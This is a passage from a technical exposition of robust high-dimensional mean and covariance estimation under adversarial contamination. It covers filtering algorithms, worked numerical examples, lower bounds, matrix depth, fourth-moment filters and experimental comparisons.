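while the error of the best estimate is of order √(d/n) + ε. Lowering ε from 1% to 0.01% reduces the second term of the error by a factor of 100, but it reduces the corresponding term of the diameter by only about 30%. Even if the data are perfectly clean, halving the diameter means raising n/d to its fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

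The region has to be this large because it must include every mean that 5% contamination could have hidden. Suppose the data look like N(0, 1). If the clean mean were a small number a, an adversary who added 5% of the data could make the whole match N(0, 1) except more than about 0.05/a standard deviations from the center. Only points that far out can rule out a, and they are extremely rare when a is small. Computation is also an obstacle, as Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that, for a broad class of algorithms, a diameter of 1/√m requires a number of samples that grows like d raised to a multiple of m.

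If both ε and the variance are unknown, a good estimate may be impossible. In the earlier insurance example, 1% of the records show a claim of $10,000 and the rest show none. If all the records are genuine, ε is zero, and an estimator with error of order σ√ε must return the true average, $100. If all the claims are forged, the clean costs are all zero, so σ is zero and the same estimator must return $0. The records are identical in both cases, so no estimator can do both. Jain and colleagues prove the general result with an example of this kind, and *Introduction to Robust Statistics* includes it as an exercise. In one dimension, knowing either ε or σ is enough. One can use the trimmed mean if ε is known, or, if σ is known, discard the most distant values until the variance of the rest is of order σ².

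## Filtering out the points that inflate the variance

When the data has too much variance in some direction, an algorithm must find a subset or reweighting whose variance is normal. Diakonikolas and Kane describe two efficient ways to do this. The first, convex programming, searches the set of permitted weightings. If a weighting has too much variance in some direction, that direction gives a linear inequality that the ideal weighting satisfies and the current one violates, so the search can discard part of the set. This takes polynomial time but relies on the slow ellipsoid algorithm. The second, the filter, uses the same direction to decide which points to remove. Practitioners usually prefer it because it needs little more than a series of eigenvector computations.

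### The basic filter

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, give explicit cut-offs for sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance. For Gaussian data the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Discard any point so far from the others that clean data would almost never produce it. With n points in d dimensions, this means a distance of order √(d·log n).
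2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
3. Find the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, 1 + λ, and its eigenvector v. If λ is at most a constant times ε·log(1/ε), stop and return the mean.
4. Project all the points onto v and measure how far each one lies from the mean along this line.
5. Find a cut-off beyond which there are several times more points than the tails of clean data allow.
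6. Remove the points beyond the cut-off and go back to step 2.

Step 5 looks for a number T such that the share of points farther than T + 3√(ελ) from the mean is above

8e^(−T²/2) + r,

where r is a small allowance for chance fluctuations in a finite sample. In a clean Gaussian, a share of at most 2e^(−T²/2) lies farther than T from the true mean. The extra distance 3√(ελ) is necessary because the algorithm measures from the sample mean, which the outliers may have shifted. The certificate limits that shift to order √(ελ).

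If λ is large enough for the algorithm to reach step 5, a suitable cut-off always exists. If there were none, the share of points beyond every distance would stay within the limit. The outliers, which are a share ε of the data, would then add the most variance if they all lay where the limit equals ε, roughly √(2·log(8/ε)) from the mean. They would add about 2ε·log(8/ε), which is of order ε·log(1/ε). But step 3 established that the excess variance is larger than that.

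The factor of 8 ensures that each pass removes more outliers than inliers, because inliers in the tails make up at most about a quarter of the points removed. There are only εn outliers, so the filter never removes more than εn inliers, however many passes it makes, and the certificate still applies to the points that remain.

The filter has to remove some inliers. If it kept them all, it could only remove points beyond the most extreme clean point. Among n Gaussian points, the farthest one along a given direction lies about √(2·log n) standard deviations from the mean, which is 4.9 for n = 200,000, and the filter would miss outliers just inside that distance. The error from these outliers grows with n, and therefore with the dimension, because higher dimensions require more data. Diakonikolas and Kane mention an earlier filter that removed only outliers, and its error grows with the logarithm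 of the dimension. It was designed for learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data.

The 2016 algorithm of Lai and colleagues also removes only extreme outliers. Afterwards, the average variance per direction is close to 1, so the half of the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues must all have variance close to 1. The algorithm uses the sample mean in those directions and repeats the procedure on the other half. In 400 dimensions this takes about nine rounds. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add, and log d rounds with similar errors produce the factor of √(log d) in the total error.

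### A worked run

In a dataset of 200,000 points in 400 dimensions, 190,000 points come from N(0, I) and an adversary controls the other 10,000, or 5%. The adversary places all 10,000 at one spot, at a distance of 20 from the true mean. The clean points also lie about 20 from the true mean, since √400 = 20, so step 1 removes nothing.

The sample mean moves by 0.05 × 20 = 1 towards the poison. Along the direction of the poison, the variance is

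0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 20² = 19.95,

whereas in every other direction it is about 1. The top eigenvector therefore points almost exactly at the poison, and λ is about 19.

Along this direction, the outliers lie 19 from the sample mean, and the clean points form a bell curve centred at a distance of 1 on the other side. The limit 8e^(−T²/2) falls below 5% once T exceeds 3.2, and the extra distance 3√(ελ) is about 2.9, so any cut-off between about 6.1 and 19 meets the condition in step 5. Even the lowest of these would remove all 10,000 outliers and probably no clean points, because the expected number of clean points beyond it is 0.03.

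In the second pass, the largest eigenvalue is about 1.09, with the excess over 1 due to ordinary sampling noise. This is well below the stopping value of 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε) = 1.45, so the filter returns the mean of the remaining points. Filtering has reduced the error from 1 to about 0.05, the sampling error of 190,000 clean points.

Poison is harder to separate from the clean points when it is closer to them. Poison at a distance of 5 shifts the mean by 0.25 and raises the variance to 2.14. A cut-off of 4 still removes all the poison, but it also removes about 20 clean points.

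### A filter that needs only stability

The basic filter compares the data with the known tails of a Gaussian. If we know only that the clean data have bounded variance, we have no known tails to compare them with, and an adversary who knows the cut-off can place outliers just inside it. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a randomised filter that works for any stable set of clean points.

The randomised filter gives each of the εn points farthest from the mean along v a score equal to its squared distance, and every other point a score of zero. It then draws a random number between zero and the highest score and removes every point whose score is at least that number. A point with half the highest score has a 50% chance of removal.

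On average, this removes at least as many outliers as inliers, provided the outliers hold at least half of the total score. They do if the clean points are (ε, δ)-stable and λ is at least 8δ²/ε. Almost all of the excess variance must then come from the outliers, whose squared distances add up to at least (2/3)λn, which is at least 5.3·nδ²/ε. The total score is at least this large because it counts the εn largest squared distances. The inliers' average squared distance stays within δ²/ε of 1 whether or not we delete their most extreme points, so those points can contribute only about 2nδ²/ε, less than half of the total.

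The filter removes at least as many outliers as inliers on average, but an unlucky run could still remove too many inliers. To bound this risk, we can track the number of outliers still present plus the number of inliers lost so far. This count starts at 2εn, because the adversary has replaced εn inliers with outliers. Since the count is never negative and doesn't rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches three times its starting value is at most 1/3. So with probability at least 2/3, the count stays below 6εn throughout, and if the clean points are stable under deletions of that size, the final error is of order δ.

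Heavy-tailed data show why the randomness helps. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 points are outliers at a distance of 40 from the sample mean, and that one genuine point lies at a distance of 50. A rule that removes only the most extreme point would lose the genuine one and no outliers. The random cut-off also removes the genuine point, but with probability 40²/50² = 64% it removes 99 of the outliers in the same pass. (It scores only the top 100 points, so one outlier escapes until the next pass.)

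The filter can also keep or remove each point separately, which makes the probability of failure exponentially small in εn. Or it can reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score. This method is deterministic but may take up to εn passes, while a random cut-off usually removes many points at once.

### Fewer passes and less memory

If the outliers point in many different directions, removing those along one direction leaves the others in place. In *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that most filters may need on the order of d passes. Newer ones need only a power of log(d/ε). *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) explains that they achieve this by choosing a direction at random. The algorithm multiplies a random vector about log d times by the covariance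 matrix minus the identity, which favours all directions with high variance, including those whose variance is just below the highest. Because the adversary doesn't know the resulting direction in advance, it cannot arrange its points at right angles to it.

Fewer passes also save memory. A cut consists of a direction and a threshold, so storing one takes about d numbers. For d = 400, storing d cuts takes about d² = 160,000 numbers, while storing a handful takes only a few thousand. The streaming algorithm therefore stores the cuts instead of the data and applies them to each new point as it arrives, reading every point once. But it needs more samples, about d²/ε² for sub-Gaussian data, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 400 and ε = 0.05 this is 64 million, compared with 160,000 for a filter that stores the whole data set.

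Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, study methods that search for the weights that minimize the largest eigenvalue. Each step adjusts the weights of all points slightly and uses one eigenvector computation. Changing the weights also moves the weighted mean, so the problem is not convex, and searches on such problems can get stuck. Oliveira and colleagues prove that their methods succeed when the contamination fraction is below about one third. At higher fractions, a search by small steps can stop at weights far from the best ones. If the covariance is known, or is an unknown multiple of the identity, these methods reach the best possible order of error for data with bounded p-th moments, and they do not need p as an input.

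### Why the filter stops at ε√(log(1/ε))

If the adversary in the worked run moves its poisoned points to a distance of 3, the variance is 1.38. This is below the stopping value of 1.45, so the filter stops and returns a mean that is off by 0.15.

| Distance of the poison | Shift of the mean | Variance along that direction | Points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19.95 | all the poison, no clean points |
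| 5 | 0.25 | 2.14 | all the poison, about 20 clean points |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.38 | none |

Poisoned points at a distance of 3 do less damage than unfiltered ones at 20 would, but more than any that the filter catches. The error of 0.15 is more than twice the unavoidable error of 0.066 for Gaussian data under Huber contamination.

A lower stopping value would help only a little, because a share of about ε of the clean points also lies farther than √(2·log(1/ε)) from the mean. Well beyond that distance, a share ε of outliers outnumbers the clean points, and the filter can remove the outliers while losing few clean points. Closer in, a cut removes at least as many clean points as outliers. Losing a share ε of the clean points from one tail would shift the mean by order ε√(log(1/ε)), so the filter would replace one error with another of the same size. Outliers at about this distance therefore survive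 the filter, and they move the mean by about ε√(2·log(1/ε)).

Diakonikolas and colleagues point out in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* that the same poison affects the Tukey median less. The ordinary median would be off by only 0.066 along the poisoned direction. One might therefore use the median along the top eigenvector and the sample mean in all other directions.

The adversary can defeat this by hiding the shifted direction among others. Suppose each poisoned point lies at +3 along one direction and at +3 or −3, chosen at random, along each of 19 others. The random signs cancel out, so the mean shifts only along the first direction. But the variance is now about 1.4 in all 20, so the top eigenvectors cannot be used to tell which direction has the shifted mean. Taking the median along each direction separately would allow errors in all 20, and the total error would grow with the square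 root of the number of directions.

### Looking at many directions at once

Poison of this kind is easy to find if the algorithm uses all 20 directions together. Each poisoned point has a squared distance of 20 × 3² = 180 from the true mean in these 20 directions. Clean points have an average squared distance of 20, and only about seven in a million exceed 60. Removing every point above 60 therefore removes all the poison and, on average, one or two of the 190,000 clean points. In a single direction, a cut at three times the clean average would remove 8% of the clean points.

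More generally, suppose that the variance exceeds 1 by at least Cε in each of k directions, for a large constant C. The outliers make up a share ε of the data and must account for a total excess of at least Ckε. Their squared distances within these k directions therefore average about Ck or more, while those of clean points average k. The chance that a clean point's squared distance exceeds a fixed multiple of k shrinks exponentially with k. If k is a suitable multiple of log(1/ε), this chance is much smaller than ε, and the outliers stand out. In a single direction, they stand out only if C is about log(1/ε).

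Diakonikolas and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for Gaussian data to which an adversary has added points:

1. Run the ordinary filter to get a rough estimate of the mean.
2. Find all eigenvectors along which the variance exceeds 1 by more than a constant times ε.
3. If there are at least k of them, project the data onto k of these directions, remove the points with unusually large squared distances there, and repeat from step 2.
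4. Otherwise, estimate the mean along the few remaining eigenvectors with the slow method that combines medians over a net of directions. Use the sample mean in all other directions.

In the directions left to the sample mean, the excess variance is of order ε, so the certificate gives an error of order √(ε × ε) = ε. The slow method also has an error of order ε. Its running time is exponential in the number of directions, but it handles only about log(1/ε) of them, so the time is a power of 1/ε. k must therefore be large enough for clean points to have predictable squared distances, but small enough to keep the slow method's running time manageable. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that a less specific quadratic test would need about log²(1/ε) directions, which would make the running time grow faster than any power of 1/ε.

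The algorithm can safely remove only about ε/log(1/ε) of the inliers, far fewer than the ordinary filter can. At ε = 0.01 this is 0.2% of them, and removing that many from one tail moves the mean by less than ε. The algorithm therefore sets its cut-offs slightly farther out, which keeps many more inliers because Gaussian tails fall off quickly.

For small ε, the error is about

(√π + 1/√β)·ε,

where β is a number the user can choose, and the running time is polynomial in n and (1/ε)^β. A larger β brings the error closer to √π·ε, the guarantee of the slow method alone, but quadrupling β only halves the second term. The proof also asks for on the order of d⁶/ε² samples, which would be 400 trillion for d = 100 and ε = 0.05.

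The 2023 algorithm for Huber contamination reduces this to about d/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors, or 40,000 in the same example. Its running time is

(nd + 1/ε^(2+c))

times a power of log(d/ε), for an error of order ε/c, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. For moderate ε, this is nearly as fast as reading the data. Diakonikolas and colleagues combine the filter for many directions with random directions. A difficulty arises when a few eigenvectors dominate the covariance matrix, because the random directions then come out nearly identical. In that case the algorithm sets one dominant eigenvector aside and continues in the space at right angles to it. At the end it applies the older algorithm to the directions it has set aside, which are few enough for this to be fast.

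Both algorithms rely on the clean data being close to Gaussian with a known covariance. The 2023 algorithm also works for some other symmetric sub-Gaussian distributions, if enough of the data lies near the centre and squared distances over many directions are as predictable as for a Gaussian.

These algorithms also require that the adversary cannot remove clean points. Deleting a share ε of the clean points from the tails lowers the variance by order ε·log(1/ε), enough to hide the much smaller excess that the algorithms test for. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) proves that when the adversary can remove clean points, no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can achieve an error of smaller order than the filter's. This is a limit on computation, not information, and the same paper gives a slower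 algorithm with error of order ε that runs in time about d^(O(√(log(1/ε)))) for fixed ε.

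## The floor for covariance estimation

The filters for the mean compare the variance of the data with a value known in advance. In practice, people usually have to estimate the covariance from the same contaminated sample, and a single distant point can make the sample covariance arbitrarily large. For Gaussian data, the floor for the relative error of the covariance is again of order ε. Fast algorithms that withstand strong contamination reach ε·log(1/ε), which exceeds the floor by a factor of log(1/ε), compared with √log(1/ε) for the mean filter.

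### One dimension

Suppose the clean data come from either N(0, 1) or N(0, (1 + s)²). For small s, the wider curve is lower within about one standard deviation of the centre and higher beyond that. The total variation distance between the two is approximately

2φ(1)·s ≈ 0.48s,

where φ is the density of the standard Gaussian. By the two-distribution argument used for the mean, a Huber adversary can make the two look alike if this distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). Standard deviations that differ by about 2.07ε are therefore indistinguishable, and the best estimate, midway between them, has a relative error of about 1.03ε.

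For ε = 0.05, the exact calculation shows that the adversary can hide the difference between standard deviations of 1 and 1.115. For adult heights, these might be 7 cm and 7.8 cm. Any estimate of the standard deviation is then wrong by at least 5.4% in one of the two cases, and any estimate of the variance by at least 11%. The adversary makes the narrow distribution look wide by adding points more than about 1.05 standard deviations from the centre, on both sides. It makes the wide one look narrow by adding points closer in, where the data are densest and the added points don't look like outliers. If the adversary can also remove points, it can hide the difference between 1 and 1.23, and the minimum error in the standard deviation rises to about 10%.

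The standard robust estimate of the standard deviation is the median absolute deviation (the median distance of the points from their own median) divided by 0.6745, because half of a Gaussian lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre. Suppose for simplicity that the centre is known. If a Huber adversary puts 5% of the data far away, the estimate is 6.2% too high, and if it puts that 5% at the centre, the estimate is 6.1% too low. Both errors are slightly above the floor of 5.4%, whereas the median matches the floor for the mean exactly. For small ε, the 68th percentile of the distances would do slightly better than their median, but only with a correction that depends on ε.

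### Two ways to measure the error of a matrix

In d dimensions, relative Frobenius error is the natural measure for anyone who wants the whole distribution, because it is proportional to the total variation distance between Gaussians when the two are close. To see why, rescale and rotate the data so that one covariance is the identity and the other is diagonal with entries 1 + λ₁, …, 1 + λ_d. For small λᵢ, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at a point x is about

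½ · Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ² − 1).

Each xᵢ² − 1 has mean 0 and variance 2, and the coordinates are independent, so the sum has a standard deviation of F/√2, where F = √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) is the relative Frobenius error. The total variation distance is half the average amount by which the density ratio differs from 1, or roughly F/4. Li and Ye (2020), in *Robust Gaussian Covariance Estimation in Nearly-Matrix Multiplication Time*, state the general result that the total variation distance and F agree up to constant factors.

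A Huber adversary can hide a relative Frobenius difference of about 4ε, so the unavoidable error is at least about 2ε. At ε = 0.05, it can hide a 24% difference in one variance or spread the difference across 100 variances, at about 2% each.

The relative operator norm, also called the relative spectral norm, measures only the largest relative error of the variance in any direction. If each of 100 variances is off by 2%, the relative operator error is 0.02 and the relative Frobenius error is 0.2. The Frobenius error is always between 1 and √d times the operator error. The floor is of order ε in both norms, because an adversary can concentrate the error in one direction. But the sampling errors differ greatly, as the table shows for d = 100 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

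| Error measure | Floor for Gaussian data | Sampling error | Samples to bring it down to ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative operator norm | ε | √(d/n) | d/ε² = 40,000 |
| Relative Frobenius norm | ε | d/√n | d²/ε² = 4 million |

The d² in the last row comes from the number of unknown entries in the matrix, and it applies to clean data too. 40,000 samples contain enough information for a user who only needs the variance along any given direction to within a few percent.

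Some papers bound the absolute error Σ̂ − Σ instead, which says little about directions with small variance.

### Matrix depth

Chen and colleagues, who used the modulus of continuity to bound covariance errors under Huber contamination, also constructed an estimator that reaches the floor in operator norm. It applies the idea of the median absolute deviation to every direction. A candidate matrix Γ gives a typical squared distance uᵀΓu along each direction u. The matrix depth of Γ is the smallest share of the data, over all directions, that has (u·x)² either at or below this value or at or above it.

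For clean data from N(0, Σ), the deepest matrix is 0.455·Σ (0.455 ≈ 0.6745²), and its depth is 1/2. The estimator finds the deepest matrix for the contaminated data and divides it by 0.455.

The worst-case error follows from the argument that bounds the Tukey median. Added outliers reduce the depth of 0.455·Σ to (1 − ε)/2 at worst, and the chosen matrix is at least as deep. Let t be the distance it predicts along some direction, in clean standard deviations. Even if all the outliers lie beyond t, enough clean points must lie there too:

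(1 − ε)·2(1 − Φ(t)) + ε ≥ (1 − ε)/2.

At ε = 0.05 this limits t to at most 0.760, and the corresponding condition for points closer in than t keeps t above 0.594. Dividing these bounds by 0.6745 puts the estimated standard deviation, with unlimited data, between 0.88 and 1.13 times the true one in every direction, regardless of dimension. The error can be about twice as large as that of the median absolute deviation in one dimension, just as the Tukey median's error can be about twice the median's.

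For a finite sample, with ε below 1/5 and the largest variance below a fixed constant, Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator, which is based on matrix depth, has an error of order √(d/n) + ε in operator norm. Under the same conditions, they prove a lower bound of the same order for every estimator. Matrix depth is hard to compute, and they recommend using it in practice only up to about ten dimensions.

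Matrix depth also works for elliptical distributions, which have ellipsoidal density contours like a Gaussian's but may have much heavier tails. Some, such as the multivariate Cauchy distribution, have no finite variance, so the estimator instead finds the scatter matrix, which describes the shape of the ellipsoids. This requires enough clean data near the median distance from the centre, for the same reason that the median needs enough data near the centre.

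### Filtering with fourth moments

A fast algorithm can treat covariance estimation as mean estimation. Diakonikolas and Kane first remove the unknown mean by pairing the points and subtracting one point in each pair from the other. The differences have mean zero and covariance 2Σ, and the contamination fraction at most doubles, because each outlier corrupts only one pair. If x has mean zero, the average of the matrix xxᵀ is Σ. The algorithm can therefore treat the entries of xxᵀ as a vector, with 5,050 distinct entries when d = 100, and estimate its mean robustly.

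A direction in this larger space corresponds to a symmetric matrix A, and projecting xxᵀ onto it gives the quadratic polynomial xᵀAx. If outliers shift the average of such a polynomial, they must also increase its variance, which depends on fourth powers of the data. The covariance filter finds the quadratic polynomial with the most excess variance and removes points where its value is extreme.

Quadratic polynomials can detect outliers that no single direction reveals. Suppose that 95% of the data come from N(0, I) in 100 dimensions and the other 5% from N(0, 2I). The variance along each direction rises only from 1 to 1.05, but the relative Frobenius error of the overall covariance is 0.5. The squared length of a point, which is a quadratic polynomial, separates the two groups easily because it is about 100 for clean points, give or take 14, and about 200 for outliers.

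The mean filter knows what the variance should be, but here the correct variance of each polynomial depends on the unknown Σ. Suppose that the clean variance along some direction is 1, and that 5% of the data are outliers at a distance of 4, half on each side. The variance is now 1.75, which by itself is no reason for suspicion. But for Gaussian data with variance 1.75, the squared values would have a variance of 6.1, and here it is 12.6. The algorithm relies on an exact relation between the second and fourth moments of a Gaussian:

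variance of xᵀAx = 2·‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖_F².

According to this formula, an upper bound on Σ gives an upper bound on the variance of every quadratic polynomial. Diakonikolas and Kane use this to improve a rough estimate step by step:

1. Take twice the sample covariance as an upper bound on Σ. Outliers can inflate the sample covariance, but deletions cannot reduce it by much.
2. Rescale the data by this bound, so that every quadratic polynomial of the clean data has limited variance.
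3. Estimate the mean of xxᵀ with a filter for data of bounded covariance. The error is of order √ε relative to the current bound, which yields a tighter bound.
4. Repeat until the relative Frobenius error is of order √ε.
5. Switch to a filter that uses the known tails of quadratic polynomials in Gaussian data, and repeat again.

The bounds tighten quickly. If the true variance is 1, the first bound is 1,000, and each estimate is off by at most 5% of the current bound, the next four bounds are 101, 11.1, 2.1 and 1.2. In the last stage, each round uses an estimate with error δ to produce a new one with error of order √(εδ) + ε·log(1/ε). Repeating this shrinks the first term until the second dominates.

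The final error is of order ε·log(1/ε), with about d²/ε² samples. The logarithm has no square root because squared values have heavier tails than the values. About an ε fraction of the clean points lie more than √(2·log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the mean, so their squared distances, in units of the variance, exceed 2·log(1/ε). Outliers hidden among these points change the variance by about ε times that amount.

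Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first such algorithm in 2016. They stated an error of ε·log^(3/2)(1/ε) in total variation distance for a Gaussian with unknown mean and covariance, and a later analysis reduced this to ε·log(1/ε). The original filter took time of order d⁵ for fixed ε. In *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019) reduced the time to about d^3.26, matching that of computing an ordinary sample covariance with the matrix-multiplication methods then available. The running time of their algorithm still grew steeply as ε fell, and Li and Ye removed that dependence.

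### Reaching order ε when points are only added

For the mean, an algorithm that examines many directions together and uses medians in the few that remain can reach an error of order ε. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues do something similar for the covariance, again for an adversary that only adds points. The covariance is much harder, partly because the median no longer works. Quadratic polynomials are skewed even on clean data. The square of a standard Gaussian, for example, has mean 1 but median 0.455.

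After a suitable rotation, such a polynomial is a weighted sum of squared Gaussians, up to a constant. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when two sums of this kind are far apart in total variation distance, most of the difference lies near their means, where outliers are easier to detect than in the tails. This lets them improve a rough estimate repeatedly, by a constant factor each time. They must also combine the covariance within the few suspicious directions with the covariance in the rest of the space, but these two parts don't include the covariances between them. They recover these missing entries by constructing noisy samples from a Gaussian with identity covariance whose mean encodes the entries.

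The algorithm needs a polynomial number of samples, but its running time includes a factor of

(1/ε)^(O(log⁴(1/ε))).

At ε = 0.05, this factor is about 10¹⁰⁵, ignoring the constant in the exponent, so the result is purely theoretical. Li and Ye listed a polynomial-time version as an open problem in 2020. If the adversary can also remove points, the statistical query lower bounds suggest that efficient algorithms cannot get the error below order ε·log(1/ε), even in operator norm.

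### Estimating the mean when the covariance is unknown

If we don't know the true covariance, we can't tell from the variance alone whether outliers have stretched the data in some direction. In the earlier run of the mean filter, poison at a distance of 5 raised the variance from 1 to 2.14. A clean Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.46 has the same variance.

Not knowing the covariance does not raise the order of the floor for the mean if we measure the error in each direction in units of the standard deviation in that direction. This is the Mahalanobis error, the length of Σ^(-1/2)(μ̂ − μ). The Tukey median's Mahalanobis error is of order ε for any covariance, because stretching the data stretches the Tukey median in the same way.

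A fast method can estimate the covariance first, rescale the data, and then run the mean filter. The mean filter requires the variance in every direction to be known to within order ε·log(1/ε), which the covariance filter achieves. The mean's Mahalanobis error is then of order ε√(log(1/ε)), the same as if the covariance had been known. The total variation error for the whole Gaussian is of order ε·log(1/ε), because the covariance error is larger than the mean error.

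This requires more data. In 100 dimensions with ε = 0.05, the number of samples rises from about 40,000 to about 4 million, ignoring constants. The same difficulty occurs in linear regression when the predictors are Gaussian with unknown covariance. According to *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026), about d/ε² samples are enough to achieve the best possible order of error in exponential time, while an earlier polynomial-time algorithm uses about d²/ε². The paper's goal is to find fast algorithms that need fewer than d² samples.

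### Fast estimates from fewer samples

A rough covariance estimate is often enough to rescale the data or to start a more precise algorithm. In principle, estimating every variance to within 10% takes only about d samples if ε is a small enough constant. Until recently, polynomial-time algorithms needed about εd². *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* reduces this to roughly ε²d² + d, apart from a small extra power of d. The same bound holds for estimating the mean when the covariance is unknown. In 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.01, this is about 20,000 samples instead of a million, ignoring constants and the extra power. Lower bounds for broad classes of algorithms suggest that efficient methods can't do much better. The running time is polynomial, but its exponent grows as the extra power of d shrinks.

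*A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) gives a much faster algorithm for sub-Gaussian data when ε is well below 1/√d. The algorithm estimates the variance in every direction to within 50% from slightly more than d samples. After rescaling, outliers that inflate the variance along a direction must lie about 1/√ε away along it, so two of them on the same side have an inner product of about 1/ε. The inner product of two clean points is typically about √d. When 1/ε is much larger than √d, unusually large inner products therefore point to the outliers.

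The restriction on ε is severe in high dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, 1/√d is 0.01, and the estimator fails catastrophically once ε is on that order. If the clean data have only four bounded moments, the limit falls to d^(-3/4), or 0.001.

### Covariances of data that are not Gaussian

*SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* points out that for general sub-Gaussian data, no estimator can keep the relative Frobenius error independent of the dimension. Suppose that 99% of the clean points come from N(0, I) and 1% from N(0, 4I), so the true variance is 1.03 in every direction. An adversary with ε = 0.01 can replace the wide points with draws from N(0, I), and all the data then look like draws from N(0, I). The estimated variance is off by only 3% in each direction, but in 10,000 dimensions the relative Frobenius error is about 3. If the clean data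 had to be Gaussian, the adversary could not hide a change of this size.

The covariance filter relies on the Gaussian link between second and fourth moments, so it does not extend directly to other distributions either. *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time* (2025) relaxes the Gaussian assumption slightly. It proves a guarantee in relative operator norm, with about d²/ε² samples, that also covers sub-Gaussian distributions whose fourth moments match those of a Gaussian.

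*Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians* (Novikov, 2025) goes further and covers elliptical distributions in polynomial time. The method first projects every point onto a sphere. This discards the point's length, which can be heavy-tailed, and keeps its direction, whose distribution determines the ellipsoid's shape. The relative Frobenius error is of order ε·log(1/ε) with about d²/ε² samples, the same as for Gaussian data. The data must vary in enough directions that the effective rank is at least of order log d. Recovering the covariance itself, and not just its shape, also requires assumptions about the lengths.

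The Frobenius guarantee also requires ε to be at least a constant times log(d)/√d. Even if that constant were 1, a contamination fraction of 5% would require about 46,000 dimensions, and d²/ε² would be close to a trillion samples. The operator norm guarantee only requires ε to be at least of order log(d)/d. With a constant of 1, the same contamination fraction would require at least about 90 dimensions.

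### Structured covariances

If most entries of the covariance matrix are zero, fewer samples are enough, but the contamination term stays about the same. Chen and colleagues show this for matrices whose entries vanish more than k places from the diagonal, as for a series of measurements in which only nearby ones are related. The error in operator norm is of order

√((k + log d)/n) + ε.

With d = 10,000, k = 5 and a million samples, the sampling error is about 0.004, compared with 0.1 for an unrestricted matrix.

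Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, study estimation error in the Frobenius norm when the covariance lies in a known star-shaped set. They assume Gaussian data, strong contamination with ε below 1/32, and variances between two fixed positive constants. Unless the set is so small that any matrix in it would be a good enough estimate, the contamination term in the error lies between ε and ε·log(1/ε), and the sampling term depends on the shape of the set.

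One example is a covariance of the form I + xxᵀ, where x has length at most 1 and at most s nonzero coordinates. The sampling error is then at most of order √((s/n)·log(1 + d/(2s))), which is about 0.008 with s = 10, d = 10,000 and a million samples. Without the constraint, the sampling error would be of order d/√n = 10, and the estimate would be useless. At ε = 0.02, contamination adds between 0.02 and 0.08, which is most of the error in the constrained problem.

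The estimator runs a tournament between candidate matrices, like Prasadan and Neykov's for means, and is just as impractical to compute. It compares two close candidates using a trimmed mean of quadratic scores, because the scores are skewed and their median would be biased. The trimmed mean introduces the log(1/ε) factor. This factor may be an artifact of the method, since slow estimators achieve error of order ε when the covariance is unrestricted.

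*Robust dimension-free estimation of simple random tensors* (2026) replaces d in the sampling error with the effective rank, for heavy-tailed data under strong contamination. The results also cover averages of products of more than two coordinates. They are nearly optimal if the data have at least twice as many bounded moments as the product has factors, which means at least four for a covariance.

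Contamination does more harm when the goal is to estimate the direction of largest variance, as in principal component analysis. Chen and colleagues show that if the variance in that direction exceeds the others by λ, the contamination error in the estimated direction is of order ε/λ. Suppose the variances along two axes are 1.15 and 1. At ε = 0.05, a Huber adversary can make the data look the same whichever axis has the larger variance, so no estimator can tell which it is.

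## How close measured errors come to the theory

An error bound covers the worst outliers an adversary could choose, and most bounds don't specify the constant factor. Experiments measure actual errors, but only for the outliers tested. With most of those outliers, filters have much smaller errors than in the worst case.

### Tests with plenty of data

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested the filter in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, which first appeared in 2017. For the mean, they set ε = 0.1 and used 10d/ε² points, or 1,000 per dimension, in 100 to 400 dimensions. The clean points came from a Gaussian with identity covariance. In half of the outliers, each coordinate was randomly either correct or too low by 1. In the other half, nearly every coordinate was too low by 1. Most of these outliers were about as far from the true mean as clean points, or closer, but they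 were all shifted in the same direction. In 400 dimensions, they moved the sample mean by about 1.5.

The experiment scored each method by its excess error, which is its error minus the error of the average of the clean points alone. With 900 clean points per dimension, that average is off by about 0.03. The filter's excess error was close to zero in every dimension tested. The errors of the sample mean, pruning and the geometric median grew with the dimension. The algorithm of Lai and colleagues did much better than those three methods, but not as well as the filter.

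Diakonikolas and colleagues tested covariance estimation with ε = 0.05 in 10 to 100 dimensions. Memory limited them to 0.5d/ε² points, which is 20,000 in 100 dimensions, while the theory requires about 4 million. Even so, the filter's excess relative Frobenius error was around 10⁻⁴ in the higher dimensions, compared with 0.1 to 2 for the method of Lai and colleagues.

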